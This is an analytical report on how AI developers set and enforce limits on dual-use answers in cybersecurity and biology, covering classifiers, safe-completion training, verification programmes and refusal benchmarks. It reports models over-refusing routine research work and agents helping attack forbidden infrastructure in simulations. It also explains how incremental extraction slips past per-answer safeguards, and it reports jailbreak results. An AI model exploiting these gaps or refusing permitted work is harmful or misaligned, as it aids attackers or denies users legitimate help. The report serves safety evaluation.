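The limit can also tighten for particular users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. It also gave its monitoring systems more context about these users and improved how its safeguards handle context from separate conversations. Using context across conversations could catch some attempts to extract detail piece by piece, if OpenAI notices the pattern in time.

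OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement is large, but the rules already forbid these requests, so a high refusal rate gives little information about requests that are individually permitted.

### The December 2026 network test

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published results that make a limit on written detail look even less relevant. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. In April, a model had only just become the first to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

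AISI built the new network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and deliberately did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work took five months. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

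AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do, not what OpenAI lets the public do with them. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Real targets can be harder. When the security company Irregular tested the models on real software and hardware for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category.

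Even with those limits, Zero Energy shows why a specificity threshold for text can't be the main safeguard in cybersecurity. The models found the route into the network themselves, so someone using them would not have needed to know it in advance or read about it afterwards. The attack could have gone ahead without breaking a rule against step-by-step instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore need to control what an agent does and who it does it for.

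Judging actions again raises the problem that permitted steps can add up to a prohibited whole. An agent that breaks into a network takes many small steps, such as listing files or checking which programs are running, and many of them may be routine for a system administrator. But when one agent does the whole job in one session, a stateful safeguard can check all the steps in a single record.

### Removing the knowledge from the model

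Classifiers and identity checks work only while the developer runs the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. These models can still have built-in refusals, but those may be weak. TechInformed reports that UK and US government agencies tested the company's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

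For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability itself. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company announced the reduction when it introduced the model in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

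Moonshot compared the results on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts reduced the model's success on the test by only about a tenth, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. A likely reason is that exploiting a flaw draws on general programming and debugging skills, which Moonshot wanted to improve and which remain when texts about attacks are removed.

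The cuts look more useful when the model is compared with what people could already download. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 percentage points below DeepSeek's model, and would have scored 4.8 points above it without the cuts. By this comparison, Moonshot achieved its stated aim of not raising the limit for open models, even though its model is very good at exploiting software. The same reasoning would justify releasing a more capable model as soon as a competitor did, so a developer that relies on it lets the least cautious company set the standard.

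The gap between open models and the best closed ones also affects how long restrictions on the closed models matter. In 2025, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber capability. In later tests, covering models up to February 2026, it found a narrower gap but warned that open models might not repeat the more recent jumps.

A developer that removes training data doesn't have to judge a user's purpose or whether a system's owner has given permission, and users can't recover the missing knowledge by asking for it in small pieces. Someone with the weights could still train the model further on similar material. The removal also affects every user, including the penetration testers for whom Anthropic and OpenAI built their verification programmes.

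## How the written rules are enforced in chemistry and biology

Moonshot tried to remove dangerous knowledge from its model. In chemistry and biology, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly try to control how their models use such knowledge, so they have to decide how phrases such as "detailed, actionable steps" apply to particular answers. The wording passes through several interpreters, some of them other models, and the limit users encounter can differ from the one in the policy.

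### Training the model to write a safe answer

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to recognise requests they should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this approach failing in o3, which was trained this way. Two requests asked o3 for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, including figures, but refused the other, which was worded slightly more bluntly. o3 had responded to the tone, although any danger lay in the figures, which both requests asked for.

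OpenAI's replacement, called safe completion, judges the model's answer. The company first had to rewrite its internal policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old version, a model refused any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, and anything that closely resembled one. The new test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act through procedural guidance, troubleshooting, ideas or sensitive data. For example, a question about car thieves' most effective tactics now gets a broad overview of well-known methods. A model can still refuse if the user states a plan to cause harm, as in the Model Spec.

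This test is closer to an uplift test than to the Model Spec's wording. Whether an answer lowers a barrier depends on what the reader could already do, which the model can only estimate.

In the first of two training stages, the model learns by imitating examples. OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to a request, has a reasoning model consult it before answering, and records both the reasoning and the answer. Another model, also given the policy, removes the unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original request without the policy attached, so it has to apply the rules without seeing them. The examples include direct answers, high-level answers without operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative.

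In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. One grading model scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for borderline and minor violations. Another scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The reward is the product:

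*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose OpenAI forbade bread recipes and the graders gave these scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outline of the stages | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Explanation of why bread rises | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The explanation narrowly wins, with a reward of 0.6 against 0.56. If the safety grader gave the outline 0.8 instead of 0.7, the outline's reward would rise to 0.64 and training would favour it, even though a score of 0.8 still indicates a slight violation. The outline wins whenever its safety score is above 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. OpenAI's written rule is a prohibition, but under this reward a sufficiently helpful answer can win despite a small breach. The level of detail at which the trained model stops therefore depends partly on how two other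 models score borderline answers, which readers can't work out from the policy.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues tested it on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether their safety training used safe completions or refusals. On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion version gave more safe answers and was slightly more helpful. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, whose share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

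Automated graders produced those results. As a separate check, human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Reviewers' judgment | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe completion (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| The answer is the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

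The biology results are less clear-cut. In the controlled experiment, the two models were equally safe on 620 prompts related to biological risk, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3, and its unsafe answers were milder. Graders rated 14.7% of them moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking also differs from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability, as the authors acknowledge. The controlled experiment supports only the claim that the method makes biology answers more useful without making them more dangerous.

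In the controlled experiment, safe completion did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor. They also caution that the model that sorted prompts by intent tended to label ambiguous ones malicious, so some of the gain on "malicious" prompts may come from dual-use questions. Other researchers have since tried to keep more of the old approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between answering and refusing where it is and tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

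Safe completion does little about incremental extraction because the graders score one answer at a time. If someone asks only how hot bakers run their ovens, the correct temperature is helpful and, taken alone, safe, so it earns close to the full reward. The training therefore encourages the model to supply permitted pieces as helpfully as it can. Yuan and colleagues discuss attackers who nudge a model from general talk towards specifics, but those conversations end in an answer that a grader can recognise as too detailed, and someone collecting pieces may never need such an answer.

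### Screening conversations with classifiers

A well-trained model still sometimes breaks its rules under pressure, so Anthropic adds classifiers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how it built those for Claude Opus 4. For the classifiers' constitution, staff sorted uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, relevant to the threat but possibly acceptable, and clearly fine. Anthropic then generated artificial requests and answers in each category and trained language models on them to serve as the classifiers.

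Because the examples are artificial, the company can change a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for users to supply them. But the classifier learns from the examples, not directly from the rule. If the examples included many full recipes and encyclopedia entries but hardly any outlines, how the classifier treated outlines would depend partly on chance, however carefully the constitution was worded.

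*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a test of the first version of the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, of which 86% worked on an unprotected model and 4.4% on a model with classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute.

| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
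| Computing cost | 23.7% more than without classifiers | One-fortieth of the cost of running the new full-size classifier on everything |
| Testing by human attackers | Over 3,000 hours, on an early prototype | Over 1,700 hours |

In a million harmless requests, the improvement would reduce mistaken blocks from 3,800 to roughly 500. The two compute figures have different baselines, so the table does not show a fortyfold reduction from 23.7%. In human testing of the first version, no attacker found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many questions, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. One participant did find a universal jailbreak when Anthropic opened a less restrictive version to public testing in February 2025.

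Most of the successor's compute saving comes from checking traffic in two stages. A lightweight test reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. The larger classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The first version judged answers in isolation, and attackers exploited this by hiding forbidden content in harmless-looking fragments within a conversation. The new classifier is stateful only within a single chat. It can connect a question about flour with a later one about ovens, but not if the user asks them in separate chats.

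### What the 2025 classifiers were for

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic requires them once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

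The classifiers covered far less than the written ban on weapons. At first they covered only biological weapons, so chemistry depended on the model's training and Anthropic's other safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that even within biology, the company wasn't trying to block every misuse involving weapons that might kill people without causing a pandemic.

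Anthropic also did not aim to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a known weapon, although the safeguards often did so anyway. It based this approach on advice from biosecurity specialists, including staff at the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit SecureBio. They said that making such weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, and that attempts often fail and tend to get stuck at particular steps. A model would mostly help by answering repeated questions over a long period. An attacker therefore gains little from one leaked fact and needs a jailbreak that keeps working, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It worried less about jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, because the weakened model would be of little use in making a weapon.

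An attacker who needs many forbidden answers risks being caught by a classifier with every question. Someone who needs only permitted answers doesn't have to jailbreak anything, and a longer project doesn't make the classifier more likely to catch them. Anthropic's best chance of noticing that person is probably its offline monitoring, which examines stored conversations. Because no user is waiting for a reply, this monitoring can be slower and more thorough, but it can't take back an answer the model has already given. Privacy and retention rules also limit what it can examine.

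When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. It has a model write many variations on the attack and trains a classifier on them, which helps most against similar attacks and less against new kinds. The company also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. By May 2025, this programme and other tests had found a small number of potentially effective ones, which Anthropic said it had found ways to address.

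### Moving the line on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic blocked a narrow part of biology on Opus 4, then almost all of it on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Two months later it changed what it blocked again. The usage policy's ban on biological weapons stayed in force throughout.

The August update let through many more everyday health and study questions and gave clinicians more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted and now went to Claude Opus 5, as did professional biology research and drug development more generally. These categories depend more on the subject and the kind of work than on the level of detail. They also overlap, since a student revising for a virology exam is both learning biology and asking about virology. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement which category should apply in such cases.

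The fallback to Opus 5 differs from both a refusal and a safe completion because the user still gets a reply, subject to that model's own safeguards, but from a model with less knowledge of biology. Anthropic doesn't have to decide exactly which details would be too specific, because the weaker model is less able to provide them. The loss may be small for a patient with a simple question, but a drug researcher loses the abilities that made the newer model worth using.

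In August, Anthropic announced an 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks of every kind. In September, it described the improvement more narrowly, saying that the classifiers fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September figure leaves out research questions, so the fall in all biology fallbacks could be smaller than 85%.

Neither figure shows how much harmful content gets through. Anthropic said it had checked that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give the rate of misses before or after retraining. Blocks could have fallen 85% because the classifier got better at telling the questions apart, as Anthropic says happened, or because it became more lenient.

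### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the restriction on life sciences research and development. Professionals who want the newest model's full abilities in these fields have to join Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. The model's other restrictions still apply. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by the release. At that time, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic planned to widen access. The programme now also covers Opus and Sonnet models.

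One of Anthropic's experiments shows some of what researchers outside the programme are missing. Many drugs work by binding to a target in the body, so an early step in developing them is designing a molecule that binds well. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 publicly available protein-design tools and had two outside organisations test its designs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. But Fable 5.1 routes this sort of work to an Opus model.

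Anthropic had a forerunner of the programme in 2025. Under ASL-3, it could exempt organisations from some classifiers if it already had a relationship with them and had checked their legitimacy, security and record of following its policies. It continued to monitor exempt organisations and could switch the classifiers back on.

Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation. They must also describe a research purpose consistent with the organisation's mission, which gives OpenAI a way to check whether the application is plausible. A vaccine institute, for example, has an obvious reason to ask about viruses. OpenAI limits its special access programme for the life sciences to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and its reviewers consider the institutions'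 biosafety and security controls.

### The case for access controls, and the objections

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the general argument for this approach. A safeguard based only on the text of a question will turn away some honest people and help some dishonest ones, and users can lie about their background in a chat. Wybitul therefore proposes using evidence that is harder to fake, such as identity checks, institutional affiliations and government certificates.

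In Wybitul's scheme, experts would first divide a hazardous subject into smaller pieces of knowledge and estimate how often people use each for harmless and harmful purposes. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Some laboratory methods might require an identity check, and the most sensitive topics might require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer the model produced and check the user's credentials. If the user lacked the right ones, the system could respond with anything from extra logging to a refusal. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list both weapons and their precursors, as evidence that experts can divide a subject this way.

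Unlike the other methods, this one directly targets incremental extraction. The system would refuse doubtful pieces of information by default, so someone trying to collect them would need credentials. But Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down entirely into pieces that harmless work also needs. If bread recipes were forbidden, for example, people making buns would still need to know about flour, yeast and oven temperatures. A developer would have to check all of those people or let someone collect the pieces of a bread recipe.

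The scheme is easier to defend as a remedy for over-refusal than as a protection against extraction. If a developer offers verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and some of them gain. Anthropic's programme largely works like this, since it gives biologists abilities that are blocked for everyone else in Fable 5.1. Using access controls against extraction burdens users more, because the developer has to put checks on questions that people can now ask freely. Anthropic did the opposite in August when it opened elementary biology to all Fable 5 users. That was a reasonable choice for facts found in any textbook, but it also lets anyone collect them without credentials.

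Wybitul thinks the inconvenience would be tolerable. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85% of queries. Wybitul notes that constitutional classifiers already refuse about 0.5% by mistake, slightly more than the increase Sharma and colleagues reported. The average is misleading, though, because most users would never notice the system, while a virologist might run into it with nearly every question.

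Cost is a smaller obstacle for identity checks, which Wybitul puts at under $2 per user, paid once. These checks mainly discourage misuse and leave a trail for investigators, but they reveal little about a user's intentions. Checking a biosafety certificate or research plan requires more work from both applicant and reviewer. A scientist with a genuine certificate could still misuse the answers, so developers have to keep monitoring approved users.

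That monitoring makes the privacy problem worse. A verified account connects a real name to a list of sensitive questions, which creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. These tools can show that interest in a subject is growing, but to find one person who is slowly assembling something, an investigator eventually has to look at that person's questions.

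Affiliation rules most disadvantage researchers without an institution. Biosafety certificates don't exist in every country, and Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving people by hand in the meantime. OpenAI's requirement for an organisational affiliation excludes retired biologists and independent researchers, however well qualified. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a lab can join its discounted team plan only through a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit research institution. Any researcher may apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but the credits don't loosen the biology safeguards.

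## Tests of which questions models refuse

A developer's rules, training, classifiers and access checks all affect what its model will answer, so nobody can work out the actual limit from published documents alone. Researchers measure it by sending models a fixed set of prompts and counting the refusals. The set has to include prompts that a model should answer, or a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

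The main study of this kind in biology is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio, the non-profit whose staff advised Anthropic on its 2025 classifiers. *BioTIER* tested 52 models from 10 developers between April and July 2026. Anthropic's leading model in the study was Claude Opus 4.8, so the results don't cover the stricter biology classifiers on Fable 5.

### BioTIER's three tiers

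SecureBio sorts questions by how much harm the answers could do, and each tier comes with a recommendation about who should get an answer.

| Tier | Who should get an answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | Only specially vetted people who test safeguards | 249 |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Verified researchers | 149 |
| Related Biology | Everyone | 144 |

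A model that can't tell who is asking should therefore refuse 398 of the 542 prompts and answer the other 144. Marshall and colleagues also recommend removing the highest-tier material from training data.

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt needed approval by consensus in three rounds of review. The writers varied the length, tone and directness so that a model couldn't pass just by reacting to alarming words. Of the permitted prompts, 60 are close to the boundary and deal in general terms with sensitive subjects, such as how pathogens evolve or how diplomats negotiate over biological weapons. The other 84 cover ordinary biology, including immunology and stem cells.

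The researchers sent each prompt to each model ten times, each time in a new conversation. A request blocked by the developer's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three grading models voted on whether the answer contained the specific information the user had asked for. A partial answer surrounded by warnings still counted as an answer, while generic or related information counted as a refusal. For example, if someone asked for an oven temperature and the model explained why heat sets dough, the graders would record a refusal. All three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

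This rule is fair to OpenAI's safe completions on restricted prompts, because a model that gives an overview instead of a protocol gets credit for refusing. Doing the same on permitted prompts would count against the model.

### Results for 52 models

| Model | Refused, of the restricted prompts | Answered, of the permitted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
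| Grok 4.20 (May) | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 67.2% | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, the strictest open-weight model | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (May) | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest model on both sets. It refused nearly a quarter of the permitted prompts, and these refusals were concentrated among prompts close to the boundary. Its limit therefore seems stricter than SecureBio's, but it doesn't block biology as a whole. Models from developers other than Anthropic rarely refused permitted prompts on this test.

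Models from the same developer can differ in strictness. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused only 41.1% of the restricted prompts, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's practice of putting its strongest protections on its most capable models.

The models hardly agreed on which prompts to refuse. Of the 398 restricted prompts, every model refused only 10 in at least seven of ten attempts, and only 4 in all ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379, and combining all 52 models raised the total only to 388. One developer's strict limit therefore gives incomplete protection while people can use other models. How much this matters depends on how good the more permissive models' answers are. Many of those models are open-weight and lag behind the best closed ones.

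A single theme accounted for 42–45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in this theme, which SecureBio leaves unnamed for safety. SecureBio calls this a blind spot. Developers may have overlooked the theme or may consider it less dangerous than SecureBio does.

On July 2, the researchers retested four models with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the restricted prompts, up 28 percentage points. GPT-5.5 fell 15 points to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20 fell 12 points to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but in July almost all of them did, so Google had apparently changed the safeguards after releasing the model.

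The results on permitted prompts changed by at most about 2 points, so Google's model became much stricter on dangerous questions with almost no increase in over-refusal, at least on questions as general as most of BioTIER's permitted ones.

### Practical and conceptual questions

Developers also differ in the kind of question their models refuse. Marshall and colleagues compared the models' refusals using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways items in a set vary. How often a model refused accounted for 61% of the variation, and another 10% was linked to how practical the refused questions were. Recent OpenAI and Google models mainly refused practical questions, while Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual ones too.

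On the scale of detail, conceptual questions usually ask for a description or explanation, and practical ones ask for a protocol or troubleshooting. OpenAI's pattern fits its written limit on detail, and Anthropic's fits its largely subject-based biology classifiers. Some of the gap between the two companies' scores may therefore come from different intentions. If OpenAI wants its model to explain a concept that SecureBio restricts, BioTIER counts the intended explanation as an error. Different intentions can't explain most of the gap, because the difference between practical and conceptual questions accounts for only a tenth of the variation.

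BioTIER's restricted prompts tend to be more detailed and practical than its permitted ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the detail. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, kept the task the same and changed only its target. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The target was a harmless human protein in the first prompt, a protein from a dangerous microbe in the second, and a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism in the third. They then measured how well each of 19 models distinguished the extremes:

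*J* = share refused with the most hazardous targets − share refused with human proteins

A model would score 1 if it refused all the hazardous tasks and none of the human-protein tasks, and 0 if it refused both equally often.

| Model | Human proteins | Most hazardous targets | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
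| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the study, but its refusal rate hardly varied between targets. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every task with the most hazardous targets, so almost all the extra refusals by Opus 4.7 were of harmless work. Whether Anthropic's models refused depended on the kind of work as well as the target. With human proteins, they refused about 10% of structure prediction tasks and all tasks that involved making a protein more stable.

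The results for Kimi K2.6 are hard to reconcile with its results in BioTIER, where it refused fewer than 30% of the restricted prompts and almost none of the permitted ones. The two studies used different prompts, and the companies that provide access to a model may add their own filters, but neither study explains the discrepancy.

### Over-refusal in professional work

GPT-5.5 refused no more than about 2% of BioTIER's permitted questions, but 57.9% of RefusalBench's tasks involving human proteins. Most of BioTIER's permitted prompts are general questions that a student might ask, while RefusalBench's protein design tasks are professional research. A developer can therefore report very little over-refusal of the public's questions even if its model refuses many scientists' requests.

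*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested research work more directly. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published studies and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. The wording of the hazardous tasks looks ordinary, and the model has to analyse an attached file, such as a genetic sequence, to discover the danger. The researchers ran ten models as agents, some in more than one software environment, for a total of 16 configurations.

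Agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, depending on the configuration. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the same surface features triggered both kinds of refusal. Routine requests often contained words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs.

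Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model could examine the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The researchers also asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then rejected 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The improvement is small, and the filters left few runs in which an agent could reason about the task.

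Wintermute and colleagues use the routine tasks to measure strictness, and don't claim that an ideal model would answer all of them. They leave each developer to decide how much research to give up for safety. The concealed hazards pose a more basic problem for a specificity threshold, because a safeguard can't apply the right limit to a request if it hasn't identified its subject.

### Measuring how much an answer helps

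BioTIER records only whether a model provided the requested information. An accurate protocol and a confident mistake both count as answers, and the researchers did not assess whether anyone could act on either. DeepSeek-V3.1's 5.6% therefore indicates how much restricted information it might provide, but doesn't measure how much uplift it gives. The study also left out jailbreaks, other languages and longer conversations, so it can't show what someone could assemble from several permitted answers. Outside groups, including the research organisation RAND, helped develop the tiers, but the boundaries are SecureBio's judgment.

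*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), an older test, measures part of what BioTIER leaves out. It gave 26 models 500 adversarial prompts, written to get past safeguards, and 500 harmless counterparts. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and crime. For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer would give someone harmful help that other sources don't easily provide. Three grading models answer each question by majority vote. An answer that gets a yes on three of six questions has a risk score of 50 out of 100.

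| Model | Average risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06% |

These models are old, and scores have improved since. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which uses additional private prompts, the lowest average risk score is now 8.24.

FORTRESS comes closer than BioTIER to measuring uplift because a vague answer scores lower than a useful one. But the graders only read the answers, and nobody tested whether a person could use them. The harmless prompts are also relatively easy. One asks for an account of a famous 1950 robbery, which is much further from any sensible limit than BioTIER's boundary questions. A low refusal rate on FORTRESS is therefore weaker evidence that a model handles borderline questions well.

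A general risk score can be a poor guide to a model's safeguards in biology. Scale AI gives Claude Sonnet 4 an average risk score of 18 to 24 on FORTRESS, depending on the reasoning setting, which is better than most of the models listed by name. But the model refused only 28.1% of the restricted prompts on BioTIER. Only 30 of the 500 public adversarial prompts in FORTRESS concern biology, so a model can do well overall despite weak safeguards in that field.

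Chemistry has been tested less. FORTRESS includes 37 chemical prompts. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) used 512, but 86% of them were about controlled substances, including medicines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% and a Mistral model refused none. Developers have since replaced all four models in that study, so it mainly shows that large differences between developers already existed then.

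### Refusal tests in cybersecurity

Knight and colleagues left offensive hacking out of FORTRESS, partly because they couldn't separate harmful from legitimate uses. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tried to separate them by estimating how much work an answer leaves for an attacker. They collected 430 tasks from known software flaws and security competitions, and divided each into three requests of increasing risk. The requests are to explain the flaw, build a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration of the flaw), and write an exploit that achieves an attacker's goal. Each request starts a new conversation.

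The researchers treat all explanations as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept vary, so three security experts scored them from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means the demonstration only shows that someone can trigger the flaw, while 4 means it already works as an attack or needs only a trivial change to become one. The researchers count scores of 1 and 2 as safe.

The researchers also checked whether the scores matched the work that remained by having two models try to write exploits with and without a finished proof of concept.

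| Score of the proof of concept | Model | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The samples are small, but demonstrations that experts considered riskier usually did help more. This check is possible for code because a computer can run the result safely in isolation. A similar check in biology would require someone to do dangerous laboratory work.

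Of the seven closed models in the main test, five refused every risky request but also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. The other two answered some risky requests and were poor at telling high-risk proofs of concept from low-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they completed 59–64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could verify. Some refusals of "safe" requests may be deliberate. Anthropic, for example, reserves exploit validation for verified users, and a request for a simple proof of concept may count as exploit validation.

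Safeguards can also affect tests that aren't about refusal. *MobileCybench* (2026) measures how well agents find and reproduce software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's safeguards interrupted 25.0% of the runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of those with Claude Opus 5, while the researchers found no such interruptions with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models' scores therefore reflect both their skill and how often the safeguards interrupted them.

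A different test produced almost the opposite ranking. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) bases its limit on the target instead of the level of detail. Under this framework, agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always help with practice targets, and judge everything else by context. In realistic simulations of the forbidden targets, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. Six of the eight models refused in 5% of runs or fewer. Agents inspected the target and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs. The models were older than those in MobileCybench, so the reversal may partly reflect changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made in between.

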